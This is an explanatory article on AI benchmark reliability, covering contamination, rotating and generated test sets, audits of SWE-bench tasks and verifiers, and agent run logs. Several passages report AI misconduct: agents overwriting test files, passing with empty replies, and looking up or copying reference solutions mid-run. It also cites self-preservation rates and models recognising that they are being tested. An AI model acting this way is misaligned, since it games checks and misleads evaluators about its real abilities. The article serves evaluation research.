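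The team has since added manual checks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, 2026) describes a monthly routine that starts with 10% more tasks than the leaderboard needs, because agents' attempts expose defects that the earlier filters miss. Each model attempts every task five times in the same simple harness. The leaderboard highlights a result in red if it includes any task older than the model.

LiveBench replaces its questions gradually. It draws them from recent math competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and scores answers without a judging model. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that the first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind leaderboard claims, puts the usual rate at about one-sixth of the questions per monthly update. At that rate, versions of the test three months apart share about half of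 their questions, and versions six months apart share almost none, so their scores can't be linked through common questions.

Each LiveBench release can still serve as a pinned dataset. According to Epoch AI, a release fixes the tasks and the scoring rules. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* documents a setting that selects a release by its date, and warns that an update could break the code, for example by adding a task type that needs a different scorer.

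### Scores before and after the cutoff

In LiveCodeBench's first year, several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after a certain date. The drop came after August 2023 for a DeepSeek model, after October 2023 for GPT-4o and after January 2024 for Codestral. GPT-4o's drop coincided with its stated training cutoff, and the DeepSeek model's with its release. Jain and colleagues think the older problems had probably leaked into the training data. The different dates support this explanation, because harder contests should have lowered all the models' scores at the same time.

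Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven open models did worse on the newer tasks. This alone is weak evidence of contamination, because the two sets cover different repositories and only SWE-bench Verified had human reviewers. Comparing two versions of the same model avoids part of the problem:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
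|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% |

The update gained 4.5 points on the old tasks and nothing on the new ones. This would be expected if the later version had seen more of the old benchmark. But judging from the published percentages, there were only about 105 new tasks, too few to rule out a real gain of 4.5 points.

If scores don't drop after a model's training cutoff, that doesn't show that a benchmark is clean. *Test of Time* (2025) describes questions that a language model wrote from papers known to be in the training data, and scores on them did not decline after the cutoff. Whether a decline appears depends heavily on how the questions are written.

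### A harder window or a leaked one

Scores can also drop on later questions without any leak. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period around their cutoff, and this knowledge becomes less useful as time passes. They prove that an evaluator can't distinguish this effect from a leak using only scores and dates, however many questions there are.

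The evaluator needs a control, such as a second model whose training ended before both windows. Suppose an unchanged model scores 60% on one window and 48% on the next, and its cutoff falls between them. The control might do any of the following:

| | Earlier window | Later window | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| Control, case A | 50% | 38% | −12 |
| Control, case B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
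| Control, case C | 50% | 45% | −5 |

In case A, the later tasks are harder, which explains the whole drop. In case B, the two windows are equally hard for the control, so the tested model had probably seen some of the earlier tasks. In case C, five points of the drop come from difficulty and the other seven probably from a leak.

This calculation assumes that, without a leak, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful if the control is much weaker, and Zhang and Stadie warn that a weak control can exaggerate the leak. Their other method, which needs no second model, is to check for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff. Such a jump suggests a leak because difficulty should change gradually over time, while memorization stops at the cutoff. This method requires an accurate cutoff date and enough tasks on both sides of it.

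On SWE-rebench, GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April, the only noticeable decline among 13 entries. GPT-4.1 came out in mid-April, so under the leaderboard's rule all of the January tasks may have leaked. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3, which is older than both sets of tasks, rose from 19.1% to 21.9%. With DeepSeek-V3 as the control, leakage raised GPT-4.1's January score by an estimated 7.2 points, the sum of its 4.4-point drop and DeepSeek-V3's 2.8-point rise.

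That conclusion would probably be wrong. OpenAI gives June 2024 as GPT-4.1's cutoff, so neither window should be in its training data. The 7.2-point estimate is also noisy. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in the first window and 105 in the second, and if the two models' results correlate at about 0.5, the estimate's standard error is roughly 5 points. The leaderboard's error bars, about one point for each of these scores, are much too small for comparing windows because they account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

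Sometimes the rules change along with the tasks. The next table combines January 2026 scores from AI-Radar (2026), a news site, and from the leaderboard's own notes with the February scores on the leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026):

| System | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
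| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

A reader who followed only Kimi K2.5 would see a 20-point gain, although the model had not changed. The order of the two Kimi models also reversed. The February tasks may have been easier, but the team had also removed worked demonstrations from the prompt and lifted the 80-step limit. For some tasks, it now told the models the names of functions the tests call.

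Claude Code runs Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's harness, so the new prompt and step limit shouldn't have affected it. It gained 8 points less than Opus 4.6 did in SWE-rebench's harness. The new rules may therefore account for much of the rise, though with so few tasks the difference could be noise. The team could check by running a few models on the January tasks under the February rules.

### What fresh samples cost

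Fresh samples limit memorization, but evaluators have to rerun older models on each new set to test all the models on the same samples. Otherwise, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

SWE-rebench reruns some models and retires others. Its February leaderboard has scores for 34 systems and lists another 63 entries as "N/A". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.0% and 60.7% on the same 57 tasks, with no detectable difference between them. Readers can't compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 this way because Opus 4.5, which led the October 2025 window, has no February score.

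The model fees for backfilling can be low. SWE-rebench publishes a cost per problem for each system. If this is the price of one attempt, five runs on 57 tasks cost about $320 for Opus 4.6 and about $6,700 for all 34 systems. Larger benchmarks cost more. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, needed tens of thousands of long runs to refresh its software benchmark in July, and advises readers not to attempt this themselves.

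Small monthly batches also make scores imprecise. With 57 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the team switched to larger, less frequent batches in May, starting with 110 tasks from March to May. Andriushchenko (*SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026) published 860 of the older tasks in monthly sets with stored container images, so anyone can run a new model on an earlier set. This seems a good compromise, as long as evaluators remember that newer models may have trained on the older sets.

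LiveCodeBench has stopped adding new problems. Its sixth release contains 1,055 problems, the last from April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training agents that still uses the benchmark. That release was still the latest in July 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru (2026). If a model's training data extend past April 2025, the benchmark has no problems newer than those data to test it on.

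Some developers train models on the older LiveCodeBench problems. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model trained partly on problems from before August 2024 and tested on 454 later ones. Splitting by date is reasonable for that model, but testing it on the full set would inflate its score. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists a top score of 90.52%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

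### Samples from a generator

A generator can produce new samples without waiting for new contests or bug reports. A simple one might use the template "A shop sells *a* pens at *b* coins each. How much do they cost?" and pick *a* and *b* with a pseudorandom number generator. The numbers picked depend entirely on a starting number, the seed, so the same program always produces the same questions from seed 1, and different questions of the same kind from seed 2.

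To pin a generated set, an evaluator records the generator's commit, its settings and the seed. Storing a hash of the output is also worthwhile, because an update to a software library can change what a seed produces.

A generator can also calculate the reference answers. Bench Labs' *The 7-2026 generation* (2026), from a small benchmark project, describes a check that rejects an arithmetic question unless a stored formula gives exactly the reference answer. This prevents wrong answers in the key but not errors elsewhere, such as a scoring bug that inflated results on the previous version and was fixed in the same release.

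A generator lets an evaluator run a paired comparison on new questions. The evaluator picks a new seed, keeps it private until the test, and runs the old and new models on the same questions. Comparing the new model with an old published score from another seed is less precise. In the earlier example of two models on 500 items, using separate question sets raises the standard error of the difference from 1.8 to 2.9 points. One seed may also produce harder questions than another, although a generator can limit this by fixing the number of questions at each difficulty level.

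A new seed can't prevent a model from learning the template. A developer with the generator can produce a million practice questions, and a model trained on them will do well on every future seed without having seen any of the test questions. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on near-copies of half a benchmark raised scores on the other half.

*MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark built from modified olympiad problems, used GPT-4o to reword the problems and found that scores barely changed. Only o1-mini did noticeably worse, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and the drop was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 models tested. This is evidence against memorized wording, but a model that had practiced the same types of problem would also do as well on the reworded versions. To detect that kind of practice, an evaluator needs templates that the developer has never seen.

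### Safety tests that generate their scenarios

Anthropic's Bloom uses language models to generate tests of how often a model shows a particular behavior, such as encouraging a user's delusions. The input is a configuration file with a description of the behavior, example conversations and settings. One model generates scenarios, and another simulates the user and any tools. A judging model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

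*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates test scenarios from a configuration file called a "seed". Unlike a random seed, this file fixes the procedure but not the samples. Running it twice produces different scenarios, and the simulated user adapts to the model's replies. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the file with every result, and they expect repeated runs to give comparable rates. Bloom can send identical prompts to every model, but only in tests with a single question and reply.

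In their own benchmark, they generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, and the rates mostly varied little between sets. Each model had its own sets, so comparisons between models lack the extra precision that shared items would give. For two models with rates near 50% and 300 conversations each, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if the conversations are independent.

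Many of the reported differences are far larger. Anthropic's announcement gives self-preservation rates of 85% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Noise can't explain this gap, but Gupta and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5 was one of four models that repeatedly showed awareness of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

Changing the configuration can shift the results substantially. In one experiment, the evaluators gave a model a hidden instruction to become increasingly peppy. The instructed model's average score was about 1 point above the normal model's when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about 6 points above when other models ran them.

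The technical report only partly supports the conclusion in Anthropic's announcement that rankings stay largely consistent across configurations. The report ranked four Claude models by their bias toward themselves and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.66 when the number of examples varied, 0.63 when the length of the conversation varied, and 0.38 when the evaluating model's reasoning effort varied. The last figure is not significantly better than chance. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed.

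Petri, a related Anthropic tool, tests a wide range of behaviors with a library of written scenario instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update that added 70 instructions, bringing the total to 181, and rewrote older ones to make them more realistic. The rewriting made some opportunities for misbehavior less obvious, and several models then took less unprompted action, apparently because they did not detect those opportunities.

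Anthropic advises readers to treat Petri's scores mainly as relative, because the absolute values depend on how many instructions could trigger a behavior. If 20 of the 111 older instructions and 30 of the 70 new ones gave a model an opportunity to deceive, a model that deceived at every opportunity would go from 18% on the older set to 28% on the combined set without any change in its behavior. Anthropic ran every model in its new comparison on all 181 instructions, so those scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from the first version.

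Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Comparing a new model with the earlier results will require the old instructions and configuration files, and the same versions of the models that played the user and judged the conversations.

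## Audits of tasks, tests and published methods

Fresh samples keep models from memorizing the answers, but a new task can have a faulty test just as easily as an old one. Finding such faults requires comparing each task's instructions with what its verifier checks. OpenAI did this for two software benchmarks in 2026. Other teams have examined test suites, web environments, judging models and the papers that introduce benchmarks.

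### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February, along with the recall test it ran on three companies' models. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

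They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests that check behavior the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too strict. A user asked for type hints, such as `a : String`, in the diagrams Pylint draws of a program. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the user's report doesn't mention it. A solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks and had three experts review each one, but this task was still included.

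One SymPy task has tests that check requirements missing from its description. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the task description, it misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The original fix closed this bug report and two others, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three reports, but the model sees only this one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the other tests.

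The 59.4% rate covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose to audit because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests are one cause of frequent failure, so the rate can't be extended to all 500 tasks. The audit establishes only that at least 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, are flawed. o3 consistently passed the other 362, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions, though a model that has memorized a fix can pass even an unfair test. Their tests could easily be too weak, however, because a weak test makes a task easier, and selecting tasks by failure tends to leave such tests out of the audit.

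Some models pass tasks of this kind; GPT-5.2, for example, passed 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and that limit would be enough to explain the slow progress near 80%.

### A recommendation that lasted four months

In the same post, OpenAI advised other developers to report results on SWE-Bench Pro instead, because the recall test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model had reproduced a complete fix. This was a good reason to prefer the newer benchmark on contamination, but it did not show whether the benchmark's tests were fair.

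The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark on its public dashboard because developers were shifting to it and it would give a clearer signal.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit had led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the announcement coincided with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions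 from the projects' commit histories.

The second audit worked differently from the first:

1. An automated filter went through the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for every task, and flagged 286 as possibly broken.
2. Investigator agents examined each flagged task in its repository, where they could run the tests and study how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
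3. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Besides overly strict tests and unstated requirements, the reviewers looked for misleading instructions and for "low-coverage" tests, which check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Most of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main defect for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents for 4.1%. The shares of tasks with any other main defect were close, at 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents.

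Both rates are calculated over all 731 tasks, but only the 286 flagged tasks received a close review, so the rates exclude any defects that the filter missed. However, the engineers knew the tasks they were reviewing were suspicious, and this may have made them more likely to find fault.

The 59.4% from the first audit and the 30% from the second do not show that SWE-Bench Pro is the cleaner benchmark. The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which were only those that o3 had trouble with. As a share of all tasks, the first audit found at least 16.4%. That figure is not directly comparable with the 30% either, because the first audit did not check the remaining tasks or look for weak tests.

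### How a model passes a broken task

A score of 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks looks impossible at first, since only 70% of the tasks are sound. On 731 tasks, it means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure fell on a broken task, the model must have passed many other broken ones:

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks the model passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
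| Broken tasks whose main defect is a weak test | 30 | 69 |
| Possible score on the sound tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

Weak tests raise scores, which explains part of this but not all of it. Even if the model passed every task with a weak test, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other defects by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all, and a model that follows the conventions of the surrounding code will sometimes pick the name the test expects. It may also remember the original fix or find it during the run. "Broken" therefore means that a task's result is unreliable, whether it is a pass or a fail.

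The last row of the table matters most for comparing models. A model that scores 80.3% could have solved every sound task or only about 70% of them. A gain of several points between two versions could come entirely from the broken tasks.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would contain audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would help most, since it would replace the range of 70 to 100% with a single number. An evaluator who has kept the results for each task could calculate it for past runs without running any model again.

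### Stronger tests and the SWE-bench rankings

Weak tests can inflate scores by accepting incorrect patches, the opposite of the effect in OpenAI's first audit. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench by having GPT-4o write additional tests and running them on patches that agents had submitted to the public leaderboards. When a patch and the original fix behaved differently, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the old tests had been inadequate.

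One such task, from the charting library Seaborn, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in x or y. The original test includes only a case in which both have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then stopped with an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

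Yu and colleagues also repaired the parser, the part of the benchmark that reads test names and results from a log. The old parser sometimes read a comment as a test name. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test and missed the real one. The repair changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, though few of these changes affected a verdict.

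| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Patches that failed the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Patches that failed with the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Distinct patches that lost their pass | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

The two percentages in the last row are the shares of agents that moved by at least one place on the leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, nearly half of the effect came from the parser. Later papers often cite these percentages loosely. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) states that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are incorrect, and *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) attributes both percentages to stronger tests.

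Agents typically lost only one or two points and swapped places with their neighbors in the ranking. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo's from 54.2% to 53.6%, so they now share first place. An agent's score can easily vary by 1.5 points between runs, so the original 0.8-point gap was weak evidence that Amazon's agent was better.

A later study found much larger effects. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for the lines of code connected to each fix. Then a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. On the same 30 agents, the two sets of tests compare as follows:

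| | UTBoost tests | SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | 10 | 251 |
| Patches rejected | 105 (1%) | 2,184 (20%) |
| Average drop in score, in points | 0.7 | 14.6 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 24 | 30 |
| Correlation between old and new ranks | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The UTBoost tests changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, even though they lowered scores by less than a point on average and left the order almost intact. The share of changed ranks depends mostly on how close the scores are, so the correlation is a more informative measure of how bad the old tests were. With the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the second-place agent fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead.

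Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the original fix. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Excluding those 53 tasks, instead of repairing their tests, still gives an average drop of 11.2 points.

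Some of the remaining tests are debatable too. The study's main example is a Django task that asks for a new way of passing the database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first. The old tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a numeric password. Failing on numeric passwords is a real weakness, but the study's summary of the issue doesn't mention them, so OpenAI's reviewers might have said the new test checks an unstated requirement.

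Manual checks have given rates between these two. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of 251 patches from an early agent passed the tests but were wrong, and another in which the rate averaged 7.8% across three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The studies covered different agents, and the spread from 1% to 20% probably also reflects how hard each team searched for errors and how much it required beyond the text of the issue.

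### What verifier errors do to a comparison

Suppose a model truly solves a share s of the tasks. The verifier rejects a share β of the correct solutions and accepts a share α of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

and the reported gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (1 − α − β). With α = 20% and β = 10%, true scores of 60% and 70% become 62% and 69%. The scores look roughly right, but a ten-point improvement has shrunk to seven.

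If the error rates are the same for both models, the better one still scores higher. The SWE-ABS results suggest that error rates often differ, since the leading agent's score fell 16.6 points under the stronger tests and the runner-up's fell only 12.0. An agent whose developers tuned it to pass tests may well have a higher α than one that repairs the whole problem. Running both models on the same version of the benchmark doesn't correct for this difference.

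### Empty replies, changed websites and a missing battery

Many agent benchmarks compare a final state or a written answer with a reference instead of running a test suite. Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to assess both these and coding benchmarks. Its first criterion is that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second is that the verifier should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part covers reporting.

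Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws under the first criterion, seven under the second, and all ten in their reporting. The effects on scores ranged widely:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | +38 points |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs never vary in shape or memory layout | +31 points |
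| WebArena | A judging model accepts empty replies, and text matching ignores irrelevant content | +1.4 to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | −28 points |

In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the verifier checks only that the database stays the same, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them. It scores 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o with 35%.

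OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, suffers from environment drift even though its task list is fixed. The verifier checks for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working when the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions. The reported loss of 28 points equals the share of broken tasks, so it is best read as the most an agent could lose.

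In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 public records of failed runs on five benchmarks to see whether each failure was the agent's fault. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected the result. In another 7 (4.7%), the task or environment was broken. In total, 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0%).

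The errors differed by benchmark:

- On AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, 5 of 23 failures came from broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat met an error on the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a test from Google to prove that it was human.
- On OSWorld, 8 of 57 agents had found a valid solution that the verifier didn't recognize. Another task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.
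- On WebArena, 5 of 23 agents had given an acceptable answer that failed the match with the reference.
- On WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, none of the 24 failures was clearly wrong.

At a score of 40%, correcting 15.3% of the failures would add about nine points. But Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so we can't estimate from their data how many successes were also wrong. Their samples from each benchmark were also small.

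### Changing the judge

The same study also gives some evidence on what happens when the judge changes. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged all 150 runs, and two groups of people judged 104 of them without seeing the models' answers or each other's. On those 104 runs, the share of failures that each judge considered wrong was:

| Judge | Failures considered wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 7.7% |
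| GPT-5.5 | 13.5% |
| Second human group | 13.5% |
| First human group | 20.2% |

Switching from the most lenient critic of the benchmarks to the harshest would overturn another 12.5% of the verdicts, even if the agents did exactly the same things. The 104 runs included every case on which the two models had disagreed, so the spread would probably be smaller in a random sample. The two human groups also differed by almost seven points, which suggests that some of these cases have no clear answer.

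The judging model's verdicts also depend on what the records contain. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 then found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. Shortening the records therefore changes the verifier, even if the judging model stays the same.

Swapping a judge is easier to correct for than most changes if the evaluator has stored the full records. The new judge can grade the old runs again, so the same judge scores old and new models without anyone rerunning the old ones. Going back to a previous judge is harder. The study's records give the model family, Claude Sonnet, but not the exact version, so nobody can be sure of repeating that half of the judging with the same model.

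### Deriving the task and its verifier from one specification

In most of these cases, someone wrote the instruction, the environment and the verifier separately, and they didn't quite match. Rana and Ivanov call this "artifact drift", although the mismatch usually exists from the start and doesn't develop over time. Their proposal, Anchor, generates all the parts from a single source:

1. An expert describes a business process, such as filling customer orders: what the agent has to decide, which rules apply and what it should minimize.
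2. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program, a list of variables, rules and a goal that software can solve.
3. The pipeline picks numbers for stock, prices and deadlines. A solver either rejects the combination or proves which result is the best possible.
4. From the solved program, the pipeline generates the written instruction, the starting database, a reference solution and the verifier.

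ERP-Bench, which was built with Anchor, has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business program. In a simple case, two customers each order 10 units, the warehouse has 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and speed. The agent can choose either supplier and give the stock to either customer. The verifier accepts any final state that follows the rules and costs no more than the proven minimum, so the agent doesn't have to take the same steps as the reference solution.

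An agent that does nothing scores zero on all 300 tasks, so they don't share the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks, where such an agent can score points. The reference solution gets full marks on all 300. In 16,159 runs, no agent beat the proven optimum while following all the rules. Such a result would have revealed a hole in the verifier or an error in the program.

These checks are useful, but the second, which replays one reference solution, can't show that the verifier accepts other correct solutions. The original Pylint fix also passes its tests, yet those tests reject most other correct solutions. In ERP-Bench, the assurance comes mainly from how the verifier works, since it checks rules and total cost instead of comparing the result with a stored answer.

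Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their method does not correct a wrong specification. If the expert forgets a business rule, the instruction, the reference solution and the verifier will all be wrong in the same way. The method also requires tasks whose success can be checked in the final state of a database, which excludes negotiation or persuasion. It would be hard to apply to SWE-bench because nobody has a formal description of what resolving an issue means there.

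Generating tasks from a single source helps with version tracking because maintainers can correct an error once and regenerate every affected task, and each task comes with its settings and random seed. But one correction may change dozens of tasks at once, so old and new scores could stop being comparable.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can judge such changes only if the people who publish a score describe how they got it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for supposedly the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite.

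They then checked how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose, eight of them about agents and four about static question sets or short programming exercises. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields. The averages were:

| Field | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
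| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the papers' scores | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gives a digest for its container image. Several give only a tag, which can be reassigned to a different image, and others give no tag either. A reader who follows the instructions a year later may therefore test a model in a different environment without noticing.

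The harness field, which applies only to the agent papers, does not pull their average down, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it does. In their table, the agent average without that field is 0.36. The gap between the agent and static papers comes from version details, cost and the breakdown of failures. The agent papers did slightly better than the static ones on model and sampling settings.

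The audit is a pilot in which one person scored every paper in a single pass, so there is no measure of how far a second rater would agree. It lists three scores that could have gone the other way, though changing them would move the agent average only to between 0.36 and 0.39. A more serious problem is that the rater may have applied the rules unevenly. The AgentBench paper received full marks for its sampling settings although it doesn't name the software that ran the open-weight models. The SWE-bench paper also states its sampling method and the number of attempts, but it received half marks because of the same omission.

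The auditor couldn't open the full text of two agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, in the chosen format and relied on their abstracts and code repositories, so their scores of 0.30 may be too low. The finding about image digests depends less on judgment than the averages do, because a paper either gives a digest or doesn't, but for these two papers it is also based on an incomplete reading.

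## What run logs show about agents finding the answers

Disclosing every version and digest doesn't show how an agent reached its answers. A model answering a closed set of questions can draw only on its training and the prompt. An agent with tools can also find the answer while it works, for example in a project's later history or on a website that reproduces the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this solution contamination. It can happen even if the benchmark came out after the model.

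People who fix bugs also search the web, but when they start work, nobody has published the fix. An agent that copies an existing fix therefore doesn't show how well it could fix a new bug.

Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of contamination is specific to a single run, because it depends on which model ran, what it could access and whether it looked for the answers. Benchmark creators can't rule it out in advance for every user, so evaluators have to check the logs, which record what each agent wrote, ran and read.

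### Rare cases in 2025

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used language models to search some of the logs for particular behaviors. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the reference answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper online.

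The small count of eight comes from a detailed search that covered only 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks, less than 8% of all runs. Kapoor and colleagues also checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how often the search raised false alarms but not how many cases it missed.

Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that one of the harnesses distributed with τ-bench gave the model worked examples that included actual test items. They had already paid for the runs by then, and they excluded the harness from their results.

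CAISI found similarly low rates when it searched its own old logs in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by looking up the solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up the fix for two of 498 tasks, and CAISI found no successful lookups by four other models. At these rates, the effect on a score is much smaller than the random variation between runs.

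### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

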